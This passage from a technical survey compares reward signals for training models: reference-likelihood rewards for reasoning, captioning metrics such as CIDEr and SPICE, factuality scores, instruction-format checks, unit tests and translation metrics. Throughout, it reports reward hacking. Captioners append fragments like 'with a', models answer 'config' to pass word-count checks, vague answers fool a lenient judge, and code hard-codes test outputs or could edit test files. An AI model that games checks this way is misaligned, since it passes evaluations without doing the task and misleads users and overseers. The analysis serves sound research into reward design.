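| Mean probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 3.7 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 32.2 | 18.3 | 2.3 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards led to similar accuracy, but only the log-probability rewards brought perplexity clearly below that of supervised training. The exact-match reward led to much worse perplexity, raising it from 13.1 to 34.9 for Qwen on DeepScaleR. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a probability reward falls by less than 0.01, while a log-probability reward falls by 4.6. Models trained on log-probability therefore learn to give every plausible answer some probability.

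The same caution lowers accuracy when the model samples its answers, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. Across the four combinations of model and task, log-probability training scored 7 to 13 points lower than exact match on sampled answers. With only four traces per problem, it also scored slightly lower on greedy answers in three of the four combinations. Log-probability is therefore a good reward for a model that will answer greedily but a poor one for a model that will sample at full randomness.

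In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained one model with an exact-match reward and another with a log-probability reward, using the same 21,204 questions. With greedy decoding, both models averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science, while on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the log-probability model averaged 36.4% and the exact-match model 34.6%.

### Long answers: the models stop reasoning

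For long-answer tasks, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a collection of general instructions called Alpaca and a set of theorems to prove. The token counts include formatting, so a count of 5 means there was no reasoning.

| Reward | Llama on proofs: perplexity | Reasoning tokens | Qwen on Alpaca: perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |
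| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward because every reasoning trace received a reward of almost zero. Before training, Llama assigned the reference proofs an average log-probability of about −1.29 per token, so a 100-token proof had a probability of around $10^{-56}$.

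The log-probability reward matched supervised training, but the models had almost stopped reasoning. The gradient shows why the two methods then become nearly the same. Because the model in training also computes the reward, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log \pi(a^*|x,z) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(z|x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^*|x,z)\big].$$

The first term is the usual policy gradient with baseline $b$. The second is ordinary next-token training on the reference answer $a^*$, which still applies when the trace is empty.

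Traces probably began to get shorter because the untrained models were not adapted to reasoning before an answer. At the start, they gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a sampled trace. Among 1,000 traces for the same problem, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after the longer ones. On the short mathematics answers, reasoning also shrank at first under log-probability rewards, but its length later recovered.

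Several remedies preserved the reasoning but did not make it useful. A stronger KL penalty and a deduction for short traces both preserved its length, but the reference answers became less probable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried a warm start in which the model learned to predict reference answers placed after its own traces. Reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity was no better than with supervised training.

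Longer training may help. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, and JEPO eventually overtook supervised training on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also measured long answers only by the likelihood of the reference, so their comparison can't show whether the models' own proofs were valid.

### RLPR on questions in ordinary language

Many questions have short answers that can be written in several ways. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 such questions from many subjects other than mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on four general benchmarks, and on those four plus three mathematics benchmarks.

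| Training | How it scores answers | General | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Conventional reward | Fixed rules | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner | A trained 1.5-billion-parameter checker | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | Probability of the reference | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | Mean probability of the reference | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR's lead over fixed rules is only one point here. It was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where RLPR averaged 42.3 and the rules 38.5.

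A small test with human labels helps explain the gain. Annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions as right or wrong. Each scoring method's score is how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Fixed rules scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, because they rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The trained checker scored 0.92 and 0.69. Mean probability scored higher than the checker on both, even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters computed it.

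Replacing the mean with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a benchmark of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree avoids this kind of drop by excluding questions whose reference answer is longer than seven tokens, but this also excludes much of the available data.

Removing the subtraction of $r'$ lowered accuracy to 52.7%. The subtraction probably matters because negative results are set to zero. Without that limit, a group baseline would cancel $r'$, which is the same for every trace that answers a given question. If the reference scores 0.40 without reasoning and three traces score 0.30, 0.38 and 0.60, their rewards are 0, 0 and 0.20. Training then no longer distinguishes between the two traces that scored worse than no reasoning.

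RLPR also skips questions whose traces all score about the same, since they contain little to learn from. Without this filter, accuracy on TheoremQA was 52.5%.

### NOVER ranks traces and updates the scoring model

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NOVER*, computed what they call reasoning perplexity,

$$P = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T \cdot N}\sum_t \log p_t\Big), \qquad N = 1 + \log |z|,$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. They used only the ranking of $P$ within each group of eight traces. For questions with a definite answer, the trace with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, the rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for the best trace to 1/8 for the worst. Ranking prevents one extreme score from dominating an update, but the best of eight useless traces still gets the full reward.

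The factor $N$ favors longer traces. An average log-probability of −1.0 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning gives a perplexity of 1.135, which beats the 1.153 for an average of −0.8 after 100 tokens, even though the shorter trace made the answer more likely. NOVER counters this with an efficiency reward, the share of the other traces that are both longer and worse. A trace in the wrong format gets neither reward.

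On seven tasks, including science questions, social reasoning, story writing and translation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with NOVER averaged 47.3%. Supervised training averaged 38.9%, and the developer's instruction-tuned version averaged 46.4%. The instruction-tuned model scored much higher on stories, at 67.7% against 50.8% for NOVER.

In ablations with only the format and ranking rewards, some runs produced ever longer, garbled traces, while in others the reasoning shrank to a keyword, such as the name of the academic subject. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the policy changing until the scoring model no longer resembled it. They therefore moved the scoring model a tenth of the way towards the policy every 100 steps. This helped a lot, though traces still occasionally grew out of control. They report stable training for over 200,000 steps once they also added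 the efficiency reward and the format condition.

The fixed reference was also harder to exploit than a judge. On a set of web questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% with NOVER, but only 3.8% with rewards from a lenient language-model judge, which accepted the vague answers the model had learned to give. The model scored 21.6% with a stricter judge and 30.0% with a specially trained checker. Sometimes the model wrote only the first steps of a calculation, and the checker finished it and marked the answer correct.

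On a task where some questions rest on a false premise and should be declined, NOVER scored 23.4%, below the 29.7% from supervised training. The untrained model hardly ever declined, so the reward had almost no refusals to reinforce, whereas supervised training could teach them directly.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Story writing has no correct answer, but every published novel contains a reference for what comes next. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, gave a model information about a novel, including character sheets, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. The model wrote a detailed plan $\hat{p}$ for the next chapter. A separate story generator then scored the real chapter $y$ with and without the plan, and the reward was the percentage improvement in perplexity:

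$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, \hat{p})}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19 gets a reward of 5. Copying the synopsis into the plan should get little reward, because the synopsis is already part of the generator's input $x$.

A later paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), found that this reward led to very repetitive reasoning. It suggests that part of the problem is that plans include general advice that would suit any chapter. To correct for this, it measures how much a plan helps predict a random chapter from another book and subtracts a weighted share of that gain from the reward. Suppose a general plan improves prediction of its own chapter by 5% and of the random chapter by 4%, while a more specific plan improves them by 4% and 0%. With a weight of 1, the general plan gets a reward of 1 and the specific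 plan gets 4. Training with this subtraction produced more diverse plans.

Liu and colleagues used a different approach to generate short stories that explain social situations to autistic children. The model wrote a story and then an assessment of it, with the writing criteria as the reference for the assessment. The story took the place of the reasoning, so it received a higher reward if it made the criteria a more likely continuation. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human annotators who compared 100 examples preferred the new stories on every criterion. But the model had trained on those same criteria, and it still scored below the instruction-tuned version.

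### Leaked answers

A trace that states the reference answer makes that answer very probable, whatever else the trace contains, so poor reasoning can earn a high reward. In most of these methods, the model can't see the reference while it reasons, so it has to work out or guess the answer before stating it. The risk of rewarding poor reasoning is greater when some part of the training shows the model the answer.

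*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect in distillation, where one model learns from another's traces. When the model writing the traces could see the answer, 45% to 49% of traces stated it within their first fifth, compared with about 36% when it could not. Students trained on these answer-conditioned traces wrote longer reasoning but scored worse, because they had not learned to derive an unknown answer. Because the training was supervised, the study shows that leaked answers can harm a student, but not how often a reference-likelihood reward causes leakage.

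Piao and Park's full method comes closer to this risk because it gives more weight to reasoning tokens that become more probable when the prompt includes the answer. Piao and Park limit the size of these adjustments and don't let them reverse the direction of an update. Average accuracy rose by 2.5 points on mathematics and science and by 0.7 points on general questions, but they acknowledge that the weights may still favour words that reveal the answer.

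Developers can look for leaks directly. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds where a trace first states the correct answer. For mathematics problems it searches the trace for the number, and for other tasks it asks a language model. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions and penalises a rewrite that lowers the answer's perplexity too much. That penalty would be hard to use with a reference-likelihood reward, because training aims to lower the same perplexity and the penalty would also punish good reasoning.

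### Correct answers in different words

A reference-likelihood reward can also penalise reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently from the reference, like the trace in the lake example that was leading to "Victoria". RLPR's mean limits how much one unexpected word can lower the reward. NOVER compares traces against the same reference, so a penalty that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking, but a trace that leads to a different wording can still rank lower. Kwiatkowski and colleagues told their models to give only the answer in the short-answer tasks, which leaves less room for variation.

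*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) allows several equivalent reference answers for each question and scores their likelihood after every reasoning step. If the references included both "Lake Victoria" and "Victoria", the right trace would no longer have to lose credit for its wording. Listing equivalent answers is practical for short answers such as names, but not for proofs, which have too many valid wordings to list.

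## Scores built for one task

Task-specific metrics measure things that BLEU doesn't, such as whether a caption names the objects it should or whether a program runs. Each usually measures one part of the task well and leaves the rest unscored.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, so two outputs with equal scores keep their original relative odds, however much they differ in unscored quality. Training therefore lowers unscored quality only if outputs that neglect it tend to score higher. They often do, because an output that attempts less has fewer chances to fail the check.

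### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted a metric for how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image. CIDEr gives each n-gram $k$ in a text the weight

$$g_k = (\text{share of the text's n-grams that are } k) \times \log \frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images whose references contain } k}.$$

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image gets a weight of zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. For one that occurs with 1 image in 100, the logarithm is 4.6. The weights for all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption $c$ and its $m$ references $s_j$:

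$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert\, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}.$$

CIDEr averages this over n-grams of one to four words. In a test with 24 references per image, it predicted which of two captions was closer to the human consensus 82% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to optimise the metric and noticed that long captions could score well by repeating words that were likely to match. Their variant CIDEr-D therefore clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does, and multiplies the similarity to each reference by

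$$e^{-(l_c - l_s)^2 / 72},$$

where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference. It also stops treating different forms of a word as the same. Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D as their reward. Training on it raised CIDEr by 15.4 points, compared with 6.8 for training on ROUGE-L and 3.5 for BLEU.

### Captions that end in "with a"

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examines the captions behind such gains, using models trained on COCO, a set of about 123,000 photos with at least five human captions each. After self-critical training on CIDEr, 46.4% of one model's captions ended in a fragment such as "with a" or "on a", as in "a tall building with a clock tower with a".

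| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 89.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward | 101.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 24.6 | 46.4% |
| Same captions, fragments removed | 96.1 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, four-word rule | 96.7 | 29.1 | 51.4 | 23.9 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, language-model rule | 99.4 | 30.9 | 52.7 | 24.6 | 0% |

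Removing the fragments lowered CIDEr by 5.7 points, so nearly half of the 12-point gain from training came from broken endings. The other three metrics also fell, so the fault would not have shown up in any of them. Without the fragments, METEOR was slightly below its level before reward training.

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, trace the endings to the length penalty, which Vedantam and colleagues had added to discourage another kind of gaming. A caption three words shorter than a reference keeps 88% of its similarity score. Adding "with a" leaves it only one word short, so it keeps 99%, a gain of 12% before any new matches. The added words themselves lower the score only slightly, because such common words have low weights.

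A fragment also lets the model avoid choosing a noun. One caption from Li and colleagues read "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a". It scored 1.87 on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE, while the same caption completed with "shower" scored 2.46. The right noun scores highest, but a wrong one adds a rare n-gram that matches nothing, so stopping after "and a" is safer when the next object is uncertain. Such fragments can even outscore human captions. For one photo, "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" had a CIDEr score of 2.57, compared with 2.10 for a human caption.

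The problem comes partly from how the software counts words. Rennie and colleagues found that these fragments accounted for most of the gains when the score left out the end-of-sentence marker. If the marker counts as a word, "a" followed by the end of the sentence becomes a word pair that references hardly ever contain.

Guo and colleagues instead restricted what the model could write. Under their four-word rule, the model could choose a word only if it completed a four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This cut the average number of available words from over 9,000 to 56. They also tried a rule that excluded words to which a separate language model gave very low probability. In a larger model that could focus on parts of the image, this second rule reduced broken endings from 43.7% to zero, while the CIDEr score was 105.9 with the rule and 105.7 without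 it, so the fragments were unnecessary for a high score. Volunteers compared captions from the larger model with and without the four-word rule. They preferred the captions written under the rule in 400 of 1,000 judgments and the others in 251.

Other captioning models have shown the same fault. *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (2020) reports that self-critical training raised CIDEr but produced captions with endings such as "with a" and repeated words such as "a a".

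### Why CIDEr favours generic captions

A caption can score well by leaving out detail. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) notes that CIDEr-D promotes short, generic captions because the metric averages similarity over the reference captions.

Suppose five people describe a photo. All mention a dog and a frisbee, and each adds one detail that the others don't. If we count only these words and weight them equally, the caption "dog, frisbee" has a similarity of $2/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3}) = 0.82$ with each reference. Adding one person's detail raises the similarity with that person's caption to 1 but lowers it to 0.67 with the other four. The average falls from 0.82 to 0.73, although the caption is still correct and now more informative. Weighting the detail more heavily because it is rare makes the loss larger.

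Training without a KL penalty can make this worse. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) states that self-critical training lacks this penalty and is therefore prone to mode collapse, in which a model writes only a few kinds of output. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 59% of the captions from the larger CIDEr-trained model did not occur in the training data. With the four-word rule, the share was 78%.

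### SPICE and its scene graphs

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, proposed scoring what a caption claims about the image. Software parses the caption into a scene graph, a set of objects, attributes and relations. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six facts: there is a girl, there is a court, the girl is young, she is standing, the court is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. The references for an image are merged into one graph in the same way. With $c$ facts in the caption, $r$ in the references and $m$ that match,

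$$\mathrm{SPICE} = \frac{2m}{c + r}.$$

A relation must match completely, so "girl on court" earns nothing for "dog on court" beyond the credit for the court itself.

Across the entries to a 2015 captioning contest, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. However, Anderson and colleagues warned that SPICE does not measure fluency and assumes captions are well formed, so a model could get a high score by listing objects and relations, regardless of grammar.

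Under the formula, adding a fact that has a probability $p$ of matching raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above half the current score. Captioning models typically score about 0.2, so a model gains by adding any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right. Repeating a fact doesn't lower the score, because a repeated fact counts only once.

### Training on SPICE, and on SPICE with CIDEr

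Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioning model with SPICE as the only reward. For a photo of a fire truck, its caption began "a red double decker bus on a city street" and then kept mentioning the street and another bus until the 30-token limit on all outputs cut it off mid-phrase. Each new phrase relates objects the caption has already named, so it can add a matching relation without adding another object that might be wrong.

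"Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr" proposes SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, as a reward for training image captioners. Captioners trained on SPICE alone often repeat phrases. Adding CIDEr discourages this because it compares sequences of up to four words with those in human-written captions. The paper also tests other rewards, including a weighted sum of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr.

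| Reward | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 96.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 | 34.6 |
| CIDEr | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum of four metrics | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

The model trained on the weighted sum scored higher than the SPIDEr model on every metric in the table, but people preferred the SPIDEr model's captions. Raters judged captions for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent. They rated 38% of the warm start's captions better than bad. Both reward-trained models had a higher share, with SPIDEr four points ahead of the weighted sum (p = 0.014). Human captions reached 87% in a separate check. The raters saw no captions from models trained on SPICE or CIDEr alone, so the study supports adding SPICE to a mixture but doesn't measure how much each part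 contributed.

Adding the two scores with equal weights also doesn't give them equal influence. SPICE can't exceed 1, while the CIDEr score of a single caption can be above 2.5. This may be why adding SPICE didn't fix all the broken endings. Li and colleagues used the same sum as their reward, and their examples still include "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a".

Their breakdown of SPICE also shows how uneven an improvement can be. On a scale of 100, reward training raised the score for the number of objects from 2.2 to 12.7, barely changed the score for relations (5.6 to 5.8), and lowered the score for size from 4.9 to 3.7. Adding supervision from human captions, with separate gradient steps for the two goals, raised the relations score to 7.4 and returned the size score to 4.9.

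A score for the whole caption also does not identify which word is wrong. *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* (Li and Chen, 2020) gives an example in which a caption with a wrong verb and one with a wrong object get the same learned reward. The paper proposes learning a separate reward for each word.

### Factual consistency: the safest answer is short

A factuality reward compares a text with evidence, whereas captioning metrics compare it with captions people wrote. For a summary, the reward can be a classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. For a long answer, software can split the text into claims and check each one against a source. If the source supports $k$ of $n$ claims, the simplest reward is $k/n$.

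Such a reward would penalize the invented whisky rules that He and colleagues' quality-estimation model ranked higher. But $k/n$ measures only precision, so it doesn't account for what the answer omits. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the answer's current average. If that average is 80%, adding a claim with a 75% chance of being supported lowers the expected reward.

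The arithmetic for three invented answers shows the effect:

| Answer | Claims | With support | Share with support | Supported minus unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 |
| One sentence copied from the source | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The share is lowest for the detailed answer and the same for the other two. A summary that copies a sentence from the article is entailed by the article, whether or not the sentence matters. Rewording the sentence risks an error, so an entailment reward favours copying.

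Subtracting the number of unsupported claims from the number of supported ones ranks the detailed answer first. Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim is more likely than not to be supported. Because every supported claim increases the reward, however trivial it is, the reward favours padding, much as the rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues did. A reward for factuality therefore needs a separate measure of coverage or relevance, and a limit on how much extra length can raise the score.

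The checker is also a learned metric with its own errors. In Gehrmann's test, even the best language model agreed only moderately with people about which summaries were faithful.

### Radiology reports: words, findings and details

A single word can reverse the meaning of a radiology report. Developers can reward a report generator for word overlap with the radiologist's report, for agreement on a fixed list of findings, or for agreement on extracted details. The score for agreement on findings uses a labeller, a program that marks each finding as present, absent or uncertain. The score for extracted details works much like SPICE and also compares attributes and relations, such as the size and location of a finding.

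The example reference is "small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax". A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. The reference has two findings, and its four details are the effusion, its size, its side and the absence of a pneumothorax. The table gives scores for three invented outputs, assuming the software recognises synonyms.

| Output | ROUGE-L | Findings right | Details right |
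|---|---|---|---|
| "small right pleural effusion and pneumothorax" | 0.83 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| "large left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| "a little fluid around the right lung, no pneumothorax" | 0.40 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

ROUGE-L ranks the only correct report last and the one with an invented pneumothorax first. The labels give full marks to a report that puts the fluid on the wrong side. The detail score detects that error but weights all details equally, so it ranks the report with the invented pneumothorax above the one with the wrong size and side. A doctor might well reverse that order, since a pneumothorax can need urgent treatment.

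Radiology reports contain many stock sentences about normal findings, which are a safe source of overlap, as function words were for METEOR. Rewards based on labels can also favor normal findings. If 2% of scans show a pneumothorax, a model that always writes "no pneumothorax" is right on 98% of them. Scoring only the findings that are present removes that reward, but a score that weights recall heavily encourages the model to report doubtful findings. Neither labels nor details measure whether the report is readable or answers the referring doctor's question.

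### Checks on instructions: correct format, poor answer

The programs that Yoon and colleagues used as rewards make few errors in what they check. Without the likelihood band, training with them raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

One request was for a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullets. The starting model defined all four but did not use the requested format. The trained model wrote "!?!?" before each of the four words and defined none of them. This response passed the check and received a quality rating of 1.

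Another prompt asked what a piece of code does and allowed no word to occur more than five times. The starting model met this constraint with an explanation rated 7. After training, the model answered only "config", which was rated 1. On prompts where the starting model failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. It fell by 1.26 points even where both models passed.

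Short answers have an advantage under many such rules. If a rule applies to every sentence and each sentence has an independent 95% chance of meeting it, a one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time and a 20-sentence answer passes 36% of the time.

The advantage grows with the difficulty of the constraint. Suppose a starting model writes a proper answer 95% of the time and a stub 5% of the time, and that stubs pass the check in 80% of cases. Training that keeps only passing outputs, without changing their relative odds, has these effects:

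| Proper answers that pass | Stubs before training | Stubs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 5% | 68% |

Yoon and colleagues found the same tendency. Training improved constraint satisfaction most on constraints about individual words, which the starting models met least often, but it also lowered quality most on those constraints and made the answers much shorter.

On ComplexBench, a separate benchmark, the loss appeared mainly outside the trained skill. The 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 improved from 51.4 to 55.4 on format but fell from 58.9 to 50.0 on usefulness and factual accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost much less when it reasoned before answering. Its format score rose from 57.7 to 63.1, and the other score fell only from 63.3 to 62.6.

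Models from large developers can also pass the checks with poor answers. Told to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Three language-model judges gave this answer an average score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 when the same request came without the constraint. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. In three pairs of OLMo 3 models, the version with reinforcement learning met more constraints than its predecessor but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so these pairs are weaker evidence about the checks than the researchers' own runs.

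A language-model judge can score qualities that the checks don't measure. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 for responses that met at least one constraint and that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. With this bonus, Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode had a quality rating of 5.32 and constraint satisfaction of 41.0%, compared with 4.95 and 43.3% for the likelihood band. The judge used the same instructions as the final quality rating, which gave the bonus an advantage on that measure.

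### Unit tests and overlap scores for code

Code allows a sharper comparison between scoring by overlap with a reference and scoring by running tests. Suppose a model must write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`. The reference is `return a if a > b else b`. Two tests check that the function returns 2 when called with 1 and 2, and 5 when called with 5 and 3.

| Output | ROUGE-L | Tests passed | Correct |
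|---|---|---|---|
| `return a if a < b else b` | 0.88 | 0 of 2 | No |
| `return 2 if a == 1 else 5` | 0.50 | 2 of 2 | No |
| `return max(a, b)` | 0.40 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

Overlap metrics reward code for resembling the reference, whether or not it runs. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, they can give the highest score to a function that returns the smaller one, because it differs from the reference by only one symbol, and the lowest score to a correct solution that is written differently.

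Unit tests accept any correct solution, however the model writes it, but they check only the inputs they contain. The second function hard-codes the expected answers and earns the same reward as the correct one. Adding tests makes this harder, especially if a program generates new inputs at random for each run. The model must also be unable to edit the test files, since it could otherwise change the expected results. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier reports of models that exploited flaws in verification procedures.

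Even if tests cover every input to a function, they measure only what it returns. They don't measure whether another programmer can read the code, and they measure speed or security only if someone has written a test for it. A score based on overlap with well-written code gives some credit for conventional style, but it measures style too indirectly to be a good reward for it.

If all samples fail every test, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, whereas overlap scores nearly always differ between samples. Rewarding the share of tests passed helps, but it can also reward empty solutions. For example, `return False` passes half of a balanced set of tests for a function that returns true or false.

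### When a checkable score is safe

Developers often regard a score that a program can check as the safest kind of reward, since there is no neural network to fool. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a single colon as a correct answer, but an exact comparison with the reference would reject it. A program also applies the same standard when the model starts to write text unlike anything in a training set of human ratings.

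The instruction-following results show the limit of that argument. The checks were accurate, since "config" repeats no word more than five times. The damage came from the parts of the request they didn't cover, so making them more accurate wouldn't have helped. When an exact check covers only part of a request, it can help to add a judge that covers all of it, even if the judge is noisy.

A checkable score is therefore safest when passing the check amounts to doing the task. A sorting function comes close, because its required output is fully defined and a program can test it on thousands of fresh lists. So does a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, if the user wants only the number. If the user is a student who wants to learn the method, the same check covers only the last line, and a wrong or incomprehensible explanation earns the full reward as long as the number is right.

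## Translation models trained on different metrics

Translation suits controlled comparisons of rewards because both word-overlap and learned metrics apply to it. Researchers can keep the model and training sentences the same and change only the reward. A bad reward can ruin the model, as BLEURT did when Yan and colleagues trained an English-German system on it. In many other experiments, every reward leads to readable translations, and different metrics rank different ones best.

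### BLEURT against smoothed BLEU

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) made an early comparison in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. They took working models that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, then trained each one further with either BLEURT or smoothed BLEU as the reward. Smoothed BLEU is a version of BLEU that avoids zero scores for single sentences.

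For each source sentence, the model generated ten candidates with beam search. Let $y^+$ be the candidate with the highest reward, $y^-$ the one with the lowest, and $s(y)$ the score that the translation model itself gives a candidate. Training minimised

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big),$$

so the model had to score the best candidate above the worst by at least a margin $m$. An older version of this loss lowers the score of the model's favourite among the other candidates instead of the worst one. With BLEURT, that made training unstable, because the favourite may also have a high reward, and pushing it down can bring a worse translation to the top.

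| Source language | BLEU score: no reward | Smoothed-BLEU reward | BLEURT reward | BLEURT score: no reward | Smoothed-BLEU reward | BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

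Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT for all four languages and lowered BLEU for three of them, by eight points for Japanese. Training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by less than one point in every language. One reason for the small gain is that two candidates get the same smoothed BLEU if they differ only in words that don't match the reference. Beam search produces very similar candidates, so such ties are common and give the model little to learn from.

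Shu and colleagues report BLEURT gains of 11% to 80%, but these percentages mean little because BLEURT has no natural zero. The scores of individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the average gains of 0.008 to 0.069 were 2% to 14% of a standard deviation.

### What the fall in BLEU meant to readers

Workers on Mechanical Turk compared the models' translations for three of the four languages, with 50 sentences for each pair of models and three workers per sentence. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). Few workers could read the source languages, so they compared the translations with the reference. The table shows how often the majority found the BLEURT-trained model's translation better or worse than the original model's. Most of the remaining sentences were ties.

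| Source language | Adequacy: better / worse | Fluency: better / worse | Coverage: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21% / 19% | 17% / 20% | 23% / 12% |
| Russian | 26% / 19% | 22% / 22% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 26% / 29% | 24% / 22% | 22% / 20% |
| All three | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |

Only coverage improved in all three languages, and in Japanese the lead is a single sentence. The combined coverage result corresponds to about 34 sentences against 25. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

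On the Japanese test set, whose sentences average 26 words, BLEURT training changed about 12 words per sentence, and BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Yet workers found about as many translations better as worse. A fall in BLEU after training on another metric therefore shows that the wording has moved away from the reference, but not that the translations are worse. The workers' comparison covered only 50 sentences, so it could have missed a moderate change in quality in either direction.

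Workers' judgments were mixed on whether BLEURT or smoothed BLEU was the better reward. The model trained on smoothed BLEU was better than the original model on adequacy in 26% of cases and worse in 16%, a larger lead than the BLEURT-trained model had. When workers compared the two trained models directly, they slightly favored the BLEURT-trained one on adequacy (27% to 23%) and coverage (25% to 22%), but for German they favored the BLEU-trained one on coverage.

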